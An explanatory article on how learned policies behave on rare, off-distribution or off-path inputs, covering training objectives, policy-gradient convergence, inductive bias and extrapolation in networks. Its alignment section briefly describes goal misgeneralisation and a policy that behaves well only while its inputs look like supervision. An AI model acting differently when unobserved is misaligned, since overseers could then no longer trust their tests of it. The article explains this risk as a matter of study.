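# How learned policies behave on rare or unseen inputs and whether training fixes this behaviour

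## What is a rare or unseen input, and why does it matter for a trained policy?

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps each input to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. For example, it may map a camera image to a turn of the steering wheel, a board game position to a move, or a written prompt to a reply. The rule is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the policy does well on some collection of inputs. The trained policy still gives an output for every input it can receive, including inputs that were rare in training or absent from it.

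For example, a developer might train an assistant to answer questions, putting a year tag in front of each prompt. Throughout training, every tag reads "2025", and a grader gives each reply a reward of 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. After training, a user sends a prompt tagged "2026". The network will produce a reply, but nothing described so far determines whether it will be good.

Write $D(x)$ for the probability that input $x$ comes up in training, $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy answers $x$ with $y$, and $R(x,y)$ for the reward. The probabilities $D(x)$ make up the training distribution. The training objective is the average reward

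$$J(\pi) = \sum_x D(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x,y).$$

The inner sum is the policy's expected reward on a single input, and the outer sum averages over inputs, weighting each by how often it occurs. (If a developer supplies correct answers instead of rewards, the formula has the same form, but training lowers an error instead of raising a reward.) Every prompt tagged "2026" has $D(x)=0$, so it adds nothing to $J$, whatever the assistant replies.

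The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. Continuous inputs such as sensor readings need a more careful definition, because any single exact value has probability zero. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses the standard one, in which a point belongs to the support if every open region around it, however small, has positive probability. The paper also points out that outside the support, the probability of an answer given an input is arbitrary, since any value is consistent with the training distribution. The 2025 prompts and their rewards therefore do not define a correct reply to a 2026 prompt. If there is a correct reply, it is correct because of the developer's intention or some other fact outside the data.

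### Four situations that share a name

Researchers apply words like "unseen" and "out of distribution" to several situations that call for different remedies.

A rare input has a small but positive probability in training. Suppose one prompt in a million carries the tag "2026" and training draws 100,000 prompts. The chance that none of them carries the tag is $(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}$, or about 90%. With ten million draws it falls to roughly 1 in 22,000. More sampling eventually turns up any rare input. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that if every input in a countable set has positive probability, and the learner chooses among finitely many candidate rules, sampling eventually reveals every disagreement between two rules. This can take a long time, and meanwhile a policy that fails on every 2026 prompt loses only a millionth of the available reward.

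An input with zero probability under the training distribution lies outside its support, so no amount of sampling produces it. Even a broad training distribution can leave inputs out in this way. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* describes training distributions that cover infinitely many inputs but omit those on which the candidate rules differ. For any learner and any number of examples from such a distribution, there is some target rule that the learner fails to recover.

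In practice, it is hard to tell a rare input from one with zero probability. Finding no 2026 tag in ten million prompts is expected whether the tag has probability zero or one in a billion. Developers seldom write down a training distribution; they have a dataset and a process that collected it. The distinction matters much more in theory, because the usual formula for the probability of A given B divides by the probability of B, which works when that probability is one in a billion but not when it is zero.

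An input is "off-distribution" if it comes from a distribution that differs from the training distribution, but it may well lie inside the training distribution's support. Suppose 99% of an assistant's training prompts concern cooking and 1% concern medicine, and all of them carry the tag "2025". The assistant answers 99% of the cooking questions and 60% of the medical ones correctly, so its average accuracy in training is 98.6%. A hospital then installs it, and 90% of its prompts are now medical. Its average drops to 63.9%, although the policy is the same and every prompt is of a kind that appeared in training. *Contextures* (2025) calls this kind of change a subpopulation shift, where the new support lies within the old one, and uses domain generalization for cases where new inputs may fall outside it. A developer who foresees a subpopulation shift can reweight the training data, but reweighting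 doesn't help with a tag that never occurs in that data.

The remaining situation arises when a policy acts over several steps and its own actions decide which inputs come next. Suppose the assistant also manages a user's files and always asks before deleting one. It then never has to answer a user whose files it has just deleted without permission. Nothing in the computer or the user rules that conversation out. If $s_t$ is the state of affairs at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action taken there, a whole sequence has probability

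$$p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

and every sequence that leads to the angry user contains a factor $\pi(\text{delete without asking} \mid s_t)=0$. Game theorists call such a situation off-path: nobody reaches it while everyone follows their current policy. A small change in the policy is enough to make it reachable. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, insist on this point for reinforcement learning, the kind of training that works from rewards. An updated policy can move into regions that its data covers poorly while the environment stays exactly as it was, and they decline to count that as a change in the environment. A policy can also alter its inputs by degrees. The textbook chapter *Goal Misgeneralization* gives the example of a recommendation system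 whose choices shift its users' tastes, and with them the inputs it later receives.

These descriptions can overlap. A medical prompt that is rare in training may be common in a hospital, and a situation that is off-path for one policy may be routine for another.

### Inputs never seen and actions never tried

A policy can also receive an input thousands of times and never try some of the possible actions. Suppose an assistant produces 16 replies to a mathematics prompt during training, and the only approach that works has a probability of 1 in 10,000. There is a 99.8% chance that none of the replies uses that approach. When none does, its reward is still part of the formula for $J$ but does not enter the calculation that adjusts the parameters. *MInTRL* (2026) treats this as a gap between two objectives, because training on a finite number of a model's own replies behaves as though rewards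 existed only for replies likely enough to be sampled.

A designer can keep a policy from taking untried actions, but not from receiving unfamiliar inputs. In offline reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from a fixed record of someone else's behaviour, one common aim is to give probability zero to any action that the record does not contain for a given situation. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) achieves this by construction, because its policy only reweights actions already taken in the recorded behaviour. The policy does not choose whether a prompt from 2026 arrives, and even declining to answer is an output that the network has to produce.

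This is why different theories apply to the two problems. Exploration, deliberate randomness in a learner's actions during training, reveals the rewards of untried actions, which can also lead to off-path situations. Trembles in game theory, small probabilities of playing an unintended action, also vary what the agent does. Neither will make a 2026 tag appear if the assistant's actions don't affect the tag. Robust training, by contrast, changes the inputs themselves. Theories of belief after an event of probability zero concern what an agent should conclude once such an input has arrived.

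### Lookup tables and networks

A policy's behaviour on unseen inputs depends greatly on how it stores what it has learned. The simplest store is a lookup table with one entry per input, where training leaves the entries for unseen inputs unchanged. For example, a tic-tac-toe program might start with an estimated 0.5 chance of winning for every position and correct each estimate whenever that position occurs in play. A position that never occurs keeps its estimate of 0.5. Similarly, a table-based assistant that began by choosing replies at random would still choose at random on prompts from 2026 after any amount of training on prompts from 2025. Much of the classical theory assumes tables like this.

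Most real tasks have too many possible inputs for a table that stores an output for each one. Backgammon has around 10²⁰ positions, and a long prompt is likely to be new word for word. A network can respond to new inputs because it uses the same parameters for all inputs, so adjusting them for one input changes the output on others. This is usually what the developer wants.

A model with two parameters is enough to show the effect. Let $t$ be 0 for a 2025 prompt and 1 for a 2026 prompt, and let the assistant answer helpfully with probability $\sigma(a+bt)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Both parameters start at zero, so the assistant is helpful half the time in either year. Training on 2025 prompts raises $a$ but leaves $b$ unchanged, because $b$ is multiplied by zero on every training input. If training stops at $a=3$, the assistant is helpful on 95%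 of 2025 prompts and also on 95% of 2026 prompts, though it was never trained on the latter. If each year instead has its own parameter, the model is a lookup table, and the figures are 95% and 50%. If the years share $a$ as before but earlier training had left $b$ at −6, the same training on 2025 prompts ends at 95% and about 5%, so all three assistants behave identically on 2025 prompts but differently on 2026 prompts.

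Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built something close to the last version with a small language model. They first trained it to imitate a mixture of three scripted characters, which answer multiple-choice questions tagged up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refuse later ones. Then they applied reinforcement learning to questions tagged "Year: 2025", and afterwards to questions tagged "Year: 2026". Each time, accuracy rose on the year in training and stayed at zero on 2027. The set-up is artificial, as they acknowledge, and all three scripts prescribed the refusals on 2027. Still, the experiment shows that support is specific to a stage of training. Today's language models go through several stages, so an input can have probability zero in the last one and still get a response learned in an earlier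 one.

A neural network does not automatically fall back on a neutral default when an input is unfamiliar. *XQCfD* (2026) studies agents that first copy demonstrations and then improve by trial and error. In states that the demonstrations never covered, the copied policy may be far from uniformly random, which hinders the exploration that the second phase relies on. *XQCfD* addresses this with a network designed to return to uniform outputs in those states, which a policy stored as a table does without special design.

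According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), a network's output need not show any sign that an input is unfamiliar, because the network performs the same operation on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones. One of the paper's examples is a network that fits the curve $x^2$ between −3 and 3 with straight-line pieces. Beyond the last bend, the output continues along a straight line. If that line left the curve at $x=3$ with the curve's slope at that point, it would reach 51 at $x=10$, where the true value is 100, and nothing in the output would indicate the error.

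### Why the question matters for alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. To check this, a developer can observe the policy's behaviour on training inputs and on test inputs, which often come from the same distribution. These observations are evidence about the average $J$, but only weak evidence about behaviour on rare inputs. If 10,000 random tests turn up no failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000 (at the usual 95% confidence), or 300 failures a day for a service with a million daily requests. Such tests provide no evidence about behaviour on inputs that have zero probability under the test distribution.

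A gain from training can disappear when only the wording of the prompt changes. In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model that answers questions about images, using rewards that a program can check. On pathology questions in the training format, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 48.1%. When they put the same questions into other prompt templates, accuracy fell from 42.4% before training to 41.4% after it. Testing only in the training format would have shown an improvement and missed this drop. It was the largest drop among the seven benchmarks they ran on that model, so it should not be taken as typical.

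Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that if a system behaves badly in use, the likely cause is some difference between training and use, since a developer would presumably not release a system that behaved badly in training. Plaut allows for exceptions, such as faults that were present in training but too rare for anyone to notice. This distinction matters because more testing on the training distribution can expose a rare fault, but not one that depends on an input outside the distribution's support.

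Plaut gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee on a work surface that is always clear. When the robot is later used, a vase stands in the way. The training data doesn't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. One can add vases to the training set, but not every object in every kitchen, and some situations a system will meet did not exist when its developers trained it.

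A policy may fail on off-distribution inputs through incompetence, but it may also competently pursue an unintended goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. It may also behave well while its inputs look like supervision and differently once they do not. Plaut counts the change from supervised to unsupervised operation as a distribution shift in its own right. This shift is hard to test because a developer who observes the policy may, by observing it, supply the input on which it behaves well.

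This raises two questions about any trained policy. The first is what determines its output on an input that was rare or absent in training. The second is which of the theories about situations that never arise, whether based on beliefs, trembles, exploration or robust training, describe what a real network does on such an input.

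## What does the training objective settle by itself?

A policy's output on an input affects the training objective $J$ only in proportion to the input's probability. Suppose two assistants give identical replies to every 2025 prompt, but one answers 2026 prompts well and the other answers them with insults. Call the assistants $\pi$ and $\pi'$, and let $N$ be the set of inputs on which they differ. Write $r(x,\pi(x))$ for a policy's expected reward on input $x$, so that $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[r(x,\pi(x))]$. Then

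$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\sum_{x\in N} D(x)\,\bigl[r(x,\pi'(x))-r(x,\pi(x))\bigr].$$

If $N$ has probability zero, every $D(x)$ in the sum is zero, so the two assistants have the same average reward, and if one is optimal, so is the other. For continuous inputs, the sum becomes an integral over a set of probability zero, which is also zero. With only three possible 2026 prompts and ten possible replies to each, every optimal way of answering 2025 prompts extends to 1,000 optimal policies, not counting those that choose replies at random.

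The gradient of $J$, the direction in which training moves the parameters, has no term for $N$ either. Training can still change the replies to 2026 prompts through shared parameters, but $J$ does not depend on how those replies change.

Developers often subtract a penalty for departing from an earlier version of the model, which might seem to hold the replies to 2026 prompts in place. As Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, write it, the objective becomes

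$$J(\pi)-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the earlier model and $1/\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is an average over the same prompts as the reward, so a change on $N$ leaves it the same too.

A similar result holds for policies that act over several steps. Bhandari and Russo (2019) prove in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* that a policy minimises average cost exactly when it minimises the cost from every starting state, apart from a set with probability zero. Suppose the file-managing assistant always starts with the user's files intact, and the best policy never deletes a file without asking. Optimality then places no condition on how the assistant treats a user whose files it has deleted. Unlike a reply to a 2026 prompt,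 though, that treatment would count towards $J$ if the assistant began deleting files without asking.

### Inputs with positive probability

Now suppose the policy class is unrestricted, so that a policy can give any output on one input whatever it does on the others, as a lookup table can. Maximising $J$ then splits into a separate problem for each input:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)=\sum_x D(x)\,\max_y R(x,y).$$

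An optimal policy must choose a reply with the highest reward for every prompt $x$ with $D(x)>0$, and the size of $D(x)$ doesn't affect which reply that is. The training objective therefore determines the reply to a one-in-a-billion prompt as fully as the reply to a prompt that makes up half the data, except when several replies tie for the highest reward.

This holds only at the exact optimum. Huang and colleagues call a policy $\varepsilon$-optimal if its average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. If $\ell(x)\ge 0$ is the reward such a policy loses on input $x$, then $\sum_x D(x)\,\ell(x)\le\varepsilon$, so $\ell(x)\le\varepsilon/D(x)$. For $\varepsilon=0.001$, the policy can lose at most 0.002 on a prompt that makes up half the data. On a one-in-a-million prompt the bound is 1,000, which is no constraint if rewards lie between 0 and 1. A nearly optimal policy can fail completely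 on any group of inputs whose total probability is below $\varepsilon$.

### How frequency affects the speed of learning

An input of frequency $p$ contributes its own gradient, multiplied by $p$, to the gradient of the training objective. In practice, training draws samples instead of computing the sum over all inputs, so the input contributes its full gradient when drawn, but only a fraction $p$ of draws include it. A one-in-a-million input has about a 37% chance of never appearing in a million draws.

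Rare inputs are slow to learn even when every update uses the exact gradient. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simple model in which each kind of example has its own parameter. If $\alpha$ is the step size and $p$ is the frequency of one kind of example, the fraction of the initial error on that kind that remains after $t$ updates is $(1-\alpha p)^t$. With $\alpha=1$ and $p=1/2$, the error halves at every update. If $p$ is instead one in a million, the error takes about 693,000 updates to halve, and 99% of it remains after 10,000. A much larger step size would speed this up but make training unstable on the common examples.

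This delay comes partly from the training method. Sign descent moves each parameter by a fixed amount in whichever direction improves the objective, so the size of the step does not depend on $p$. Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, behaves similarly. Kunstner and colleagues took a dataset of handwritten digits, with ten classes of about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 classes of five images each, so that the rare classes made up half the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam made progress on both halves. Every update used the whole dataset, so the difference cannot be explained by updates that left out rare examples.

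The rare items in that experiment were labels rather than inputs, and rarity alone was not enough to cause the delay. Gradient descent fits rare classes quickly if the examples have almost nothing in common, because it learns each example independently. Language data is a hard case because its many rare words together make up much of the text. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) finds that gradient descent scales badly with vocabulary size on such data. Neither Adam nor sign descent can learn from an example that is absent from the training data.

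### When a policy must treat two inputs alike

Suppose a payment program sees only the amount on an invoice and must either pay it or hold it. One invoice in 1,000 is forged, and the forgeries have the same amounts as the genuine invoices. Paying a genuine invoice earns +1, paying a forged one earns −100, and holding an invoice earns 0. The program's policy class is restricted, because no policy in it can pay one kind and hold the other. Always paying has an average reward of

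$$0.999\times 1+0.001\times(-100)=0.899,$$

which beats always holding. The optimal policy therefore pays every forged invoice. If the program could tell the two kinds apart, it would pay only the genuine ones and average 0.999.

The objective determines the behaviour on the rare input here, and the policy pays forged invoices with disastrous results. More data would not change this, because paying is better on average as long as fewer than one invoice in 101 is forged. A minimax objective, which scores a policy by its result on its worst input, would favour holding invoices.

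A large network is less restricted than this program. In *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021) conjecture that neural networks are expressive enough to avoid confusing one state with another in this way, though they leave the theory for networks to future work. Even if they are right, no network can tell two states apart if both give it the same input.

### Policies that influence their own inputs

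When a policy acts over several steps, its own behaviour affects these frequencies. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its expected total reward, weight each state by how often the current policy visits it. For a table with one parameter $\theta_{s,a}$ per state and action, turned into probabilities by the softmax function (exponentiate and normalise), *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the gradient as

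$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta_{s,a}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d^\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a).$$

Here $V$ is the expected total reward, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma<1$. The factor $d^\pi(s)$ is the share of time, discounted in the same way, that the policy spends in state $s$. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ is the gain from taking action $a$ once in $s$ and following the current policy afterwards. The factor $d^\pi(s)$ appears because a different choice in $s$ changes the total reward only when the policy reaches $s$. If $d^\pi(s)=0$, the gradient is zero however large the advantage.

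Proofs that this procedure finds the best policy must therefore assume something about which states training covers. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* assumes that training starts in every state with positive probability, and proves that behaviour in every state then converges to the optimum. It leaves open whether this holds without the assumption. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) uses the same assumption to prove that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) still assumes a minimum probability of visiting each state. Bhandari and Russo assume positive starting probability only for the states that an optimal policy visits.

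Laroche and Tachet des Combes consider full coverage of the starting states unrealistic in most applications. They replace it with a condition on the updates. If update $t$ has step size $\eta_t$ and gives weight $d_t(s)$ to state $s$, then convergence to the optimum requires

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\eta_t\,d_t(s)=\infty\quad\text{for every state } s,$$

and for a table with exactly known values this is also sufficient. With a constant step size, a state whose visits fall off as $1/t^2$ fails the condition, and its policy may stop short of the best action. Visits that fall off as $1/t$ satisfy it, but a million updates then amount to only about 14 full-weight ones.

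In one experiment, an agent moves along a chain of states and can leave at any point for a small reward or walk to the end for a large one. When updates were weighted by how often the policy visited each state, training could not solve a chain of 15 states, even when leaving at once was worth only a tenth as much as walking to the end. When half the weight was spread evenly over all states, training quickly solved a chain of 25 states in which leaving was worth 95% as much as walking to the end. The algorithm had the exact value of every action in both cases, so the weighting caused the failure.

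Training can make almost no progress in practice even when every state and action has positive probability. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* analyses a chain with four actions per state and a reward only at the end. Suppose the policy tries every action but gives the correct one a probability below 1/4 in each state. For a chain of 602 states, the paper's bound puts the gradient below $10^{-71}$, although the policy falls short of the best total reward by at least 75. Adding random exploratory actions does not necessarily solve this. *Policy Gradient with Tree Search* (2025) notes that the mismatch between the states an optimal policy visits and those that training visits can remain exponentially large.

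In a state that training seldom visits, the policy can also keep choosing an action that was best only earlier in training. The best action in a state depends on what the policy does afterwards, so it can change as the rest of the policy improves. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, calculate how long a correction takes in a single state with two actions. After $n$ policy-gradient updates towards one action, returning to the starting policy takes at least $n$ updates towards the other. If the weight of the updates shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$, for instance because visits become rarer, it takes at least $3n-4\sqrt{n}+1$ updates, which is 29,601 for $n=10{,}000$.

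The delay can compound when each decision in a chain becomes correct only after the decision that follows it has changed. In their artificial example, policy gradient needs at least $2^{|S|-1}$ updates for $|S|$ states, or 524,288 for 20 states. They caution that this exaggerates the problem, since real updates would not follow such a pattern and the example needs exponentially large rewards. The delay also depends on the update rule. A rule that treats choosing the best action as a classification problem would undo the 10,000 updates in fewer than 12 updates with a constant step size of 1.

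### Good policies that training does not reach

In the invoice example, the best policy in the class was bad on the rare input. A restricted class can also contain a good policy that gradient training fails to find. Bhandari and Russo give an example with two states, left and right. The penalty is 1 per step for staying on the left, 2 for switching sides, and zero for staying on the right. The policy must move right with the same probability $\theta$ in both states. Always moving right is optimal, but training that starts near $\theta=0$ produces a policy that always moves left.

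*Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) traces this to the advantage, which measures the effect of changing one action at a time. With $\gamma=0.8$, always moving left from the left state costs 5 in total, and always moving right costs 2. Moving right once and then going back costs 6.8. For a policy that almost always moves left, sequences with two or more moves to the right have a probability of order $\theta^2$, so they contribute nothing to the derivative at $\theta=0$. A single move to the right helps in the right state, but with the example's starting probabilities the policy spends only 8% of its discounted time there.

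Their remedy is to draw a fixed rule at random and follow it for $k$ steps before drawing again. In this example, $k=3$ is enough to escape. In general, wherever training with this method gets stuck, the expected cost is within $8\gamma^k g_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ of the best fixed rule in the class, where $g_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost or reward per step. This would not help the payment program, because the best fixed rule in its class pays the forged invoices.

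The same problem can occur in an unrestricted class if some states are off-path. DeWeese and Qu describe a corridor of seven squares with the agent starting in the middle. The left end gives a reward of 1 per step and the right end gives 20, but the two squares before the right end give −3 each. With $\gamma=0.9$, the discounted return is 7.29 for always moving left and 140.67 for always moving right. A policy that always moves left never visits the three squares on the right, so the gradient there is zero. Taking one step right from the start would lower its return to about 3.2, because the policy would then turn back immediately. The policy's behaviour on the unvisited squares doesn't affect its current return, but it is the reason that the first step towards the better policy lowers the return.

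### Early stopping and finite data

If training stops early, frequency matters even when the policy can tell two inputs apart. Suppose the payment program can now recognise forgeries, and pays with probability $\sigma(a)$ on genuine invoices and $\sigma(a+b)$ on forged ones, where $\sigma$ is the function that turned numbers into probabilities in the year-tag model. Both parameters start at zero. The first gradient step raises $a$ and lowers $b$ in proportion to 0.899 and 0.1 respectively, so the program becomes more likely to pay forged invoices as well. With small steps, the probability of paying a forgery cannot start to fall until the program pays about 95% of genuine invoices, when they contribute little to the gradient. The program eventually learns to hold the forgeries, but if training stops early, it may pay most of them.

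Longer training reduces the influence of frequency when a network can fit all its training examples. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested this by giving some examples up to 256 times the weight of others. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but for most weight ratios the result eventually became indistinguishable from training without them. A penalty on large parameters restored part of the effect. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) provides a theory of why the weights lose their influence once a network separates the training data. This resembles the unrestricted class, where $D(x)$ has no effect on the best reply. Giving rare examples more weight therefore may not change the final policy much.

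Training can also take far too long to reach the optimum. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports that softmax policy gradient converges to the optimum but can need exponentially many updates. This can happen even when there is only one prompt. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the base model gives the best reply at least one time in six. During the first phase of training, the average reward rises while the probability of the best reply becomes exponentially small. Progress then almost stops. A penalty for departing from the base model does not prevent this. Measuring the penalty from the most recent policy instead, and updating that reference repeatedly, mitigates it.

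Training on a finite sample does not constrain the policy on inputs missing from that sample, however long training runs. A developer maximises the average reward over the sample, which replaces $D(x)$ with the fraction of the sample that equals $x$. This fraction is zero for every input the sample missed, even if its true probability is positive. The probability-zero argument therefore applies to all of those inputs, which for long prompts include nearly everything users will send. If the policy class is unrestricted, a policy could be perfect on the sample and give any reply to other inputs. A real network often does much better on new inputs, because its inductive bias links them to inputs in the sample.

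## What decides behaviour on inputs the objective does not cover?

Many policies can fit the same training data and disagree on other inputs, yet training returns only one of them. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour that policy over the others. This bias can come from the weights' initial values, weights shared across inputs, penalties on the weights, the architecture (the layout of the network's layers and connections) or the order of the training examples. In a language model, it also comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

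A model with two weights can show several of these influences. Suppose a parcel costs £2 to send, plus £3 for express delivery. The price is $y=2+3f$, where $f$ is 1 for express and 0 for standard. The model predicts $\hat y=a+bf$, and every parcel in its training data went by express. The data therefore determine only the sum $a+b=5$. The model's prediction for a standard parcel is $a$, which could be any number as long as $b$ makes up the rest of the 5.

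If the training loss is $\tfrac12(a+b-5)^2$, its derivative with respect to each weight is $a+b-5$. Gradient descent therefore changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so $a-b$ keeps its initial value. If the weights start at (2, 3), the loss is already zero and the weights don't change. The model prices a standard parcel correctly at £2, but only because its weights were right before training began. From (0, 0) training ends at (2.5, 2.5), and from (4, 0) at (4.5, 0.5).

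Developers often add a small penalty on large weights, which is one form of regularisation. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2)$, the best value for both weights is $5/(2+\lambda)$, which approaches 2.5 as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. A penalty on the slope $b$ alone gives $a=5$ and $b=0$ for any positive $\lambda$, so the model's output does not depend on $f$.

| Training method | Final weights $(a,b)$ | Express price ($f=1$) | Standard price ($f=0$) |
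|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (2, 3) | (2, 3) | £5 | £2 |
| Vanishing penalty on both weights | (2.5, 2.5) | £5 | £2.50 |
| Penalty on the slope alone | (5, 0) | £5 | £5 |

The penalty on both weights can also move them away from correct starting values. Starting from (2, 3), it multiplies the difference between the weights by $1-\alpha\lambda$ at each step, where $\alpha$ is the step size. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.001$, the difference halves about every 6,900 steps. The predicted price of a standard parcel drifts from £2 towards £2.50, while the predicted express price stays within a third of a penny of £5 and the training loss barely changes.

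The units of the inputs also affect the predictions. If the records mark express delivery with a 10 instead of a 1, the smallest weights that satisfy $a+10b=5$ are $a\approx0.05$ and $b\approx0.495$. The model then predicts a price of 5 pence for a standard parcel, although the data contain the same information as before.

### How a correction on one input reaches another

A similar calculation works for very wide networks. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, build on a known result about networks whose layers are infinitely wide and which train in small steps until they fit the data. If $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and their correct answers, and $f_0$ is the network before training, the trained network's output on any input $x$ is

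$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\bigl(Y-f_0(X)\bigr).$$

The kernel $\Theta(x,x')$ is the inner product of the output's gradients at $x$ and $x'$. It measures how much a small training step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$. The last bracket contains the initial errors on the training inputs, and the kernel determines how much correcting each error changes the output at $x$. The initial output $f_0(x)$ remains as a separate term.

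The formula reproduces the parcel example, where $\Theta(f,f')=1+ff'$. Since $\Theta(0,1)=1$ and $\Theta(1,1)=2$, any correction to the express price changes the standard price by half as much. Starting from (4, 0), for example, the express price rises by £1 and the standard price by 50 pence. For a lookup table, $\Theta$ is zero for any two different inputs.

The architecture affects the formula's output through the kernel, and the initial weights affect it through both $f_0$ and the kernel. The formula is only approximate for real networks, whose kernels change during training. To the extent that it holds for finetuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset), $f_0$ is the pretrained model, and its replies are the starting point for every prompt missing from the new data.

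### Far from the training data

The best-understood case is an input far outside the range of the training data. Many networks apply the function $\max(0,z)$, known as ReLU, to the numbers inside them, including the one that fitted $x^2$ and then continued along a straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) showed that, outside that range, two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent soon follow a straight line in any direction away from the origin, so they can extrapolate a straight-line relation correctly.

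Networks built from other components extrapolate differently. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) shows that networks built from tanh or sigmoid functions, which flatten out for large inputs, approach a constant near the border of the training range. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025) reports a theorem that networks that multiply their internal signals together continue as polynomials. The shape of a single unit is an unreliable guide to the shape of the whole network's output. A single GELU unit, a common type, grows in one direction and flattens in the other, but *Exactness at Inference* found that the output of a whole GELU network diverged in both directions.

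Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard average and spread, can change how a network behaves outside its training data. Ziomek and colleagues prove that for infinitely wide ReLU networks without it, there are training sets that make the expected output grow without limit. With a single normalisation layer anywhere in the network, the expected output stays bounded for every training set. In their tests on small networks trained on a line, a parabola and a sine wave, the ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the normalised ones soon levelled off.

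That guarantee depends on starting from ordinary random weights and training by gradient descent, not on the training objective. Ziomek and colleagues also prove that some networks with layer normalisation have weights that minimise the training loss but give arbitrarily large outputs on inputs outside the training data.

Photographs and text can be unfamiliar without containing larger numbers than the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that, across eight datasets, predictions moved towards a constant as such inputs became less like the training data. This constant is the answer that would minimise training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier trained on 70% cats and 30% dogs, it is a 70% chance of cat. In the parcel example it is £5, the answer of the model with no slope.

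Kang and colleagues' explanation is that unfamiliar inputs match the patterns in the weights poorly, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds, which in trained networks roughly encode the best constant answer. Developers can use this to make a network abstain on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining, so a network that outputs these values abstains because that has the highest predicted reward.

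Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including inputs altered on purpose to fool the network, and they cannot fully explain when the drift occurs. *Exactness at Inference* describes groups of networks that gave confident wrong answers far from their training data. The theory of distant inputs also does little to predict behaviour on a prompt whose only novelty is the tag "2026". Nearly everything in that prompt is familiar, so the policy's behaviour depends on which familiar features it has learned to rely on.

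### Networks that agree in training and differ elsewhere

If the training data fit two rules equally well, chance may decide which one a network learns. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) finetuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the initial weights of a small final layer. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. On pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the judge thanked the baker" and "the baker thanked the judge", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

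A network can score well on the ordinary sentence pairs by checking whether the two sentences share their words, but this shortcut always fails on the swapped pairs. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts later work which found that the runs that used syntax and those that used the shortcut had settled in separate basins, or low-loss regions, of weight space. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) had already found similar disagreements in medical imaging, computer vision and models of health records, where runs differed from one another on the harder tests rather than all simply getting worse.

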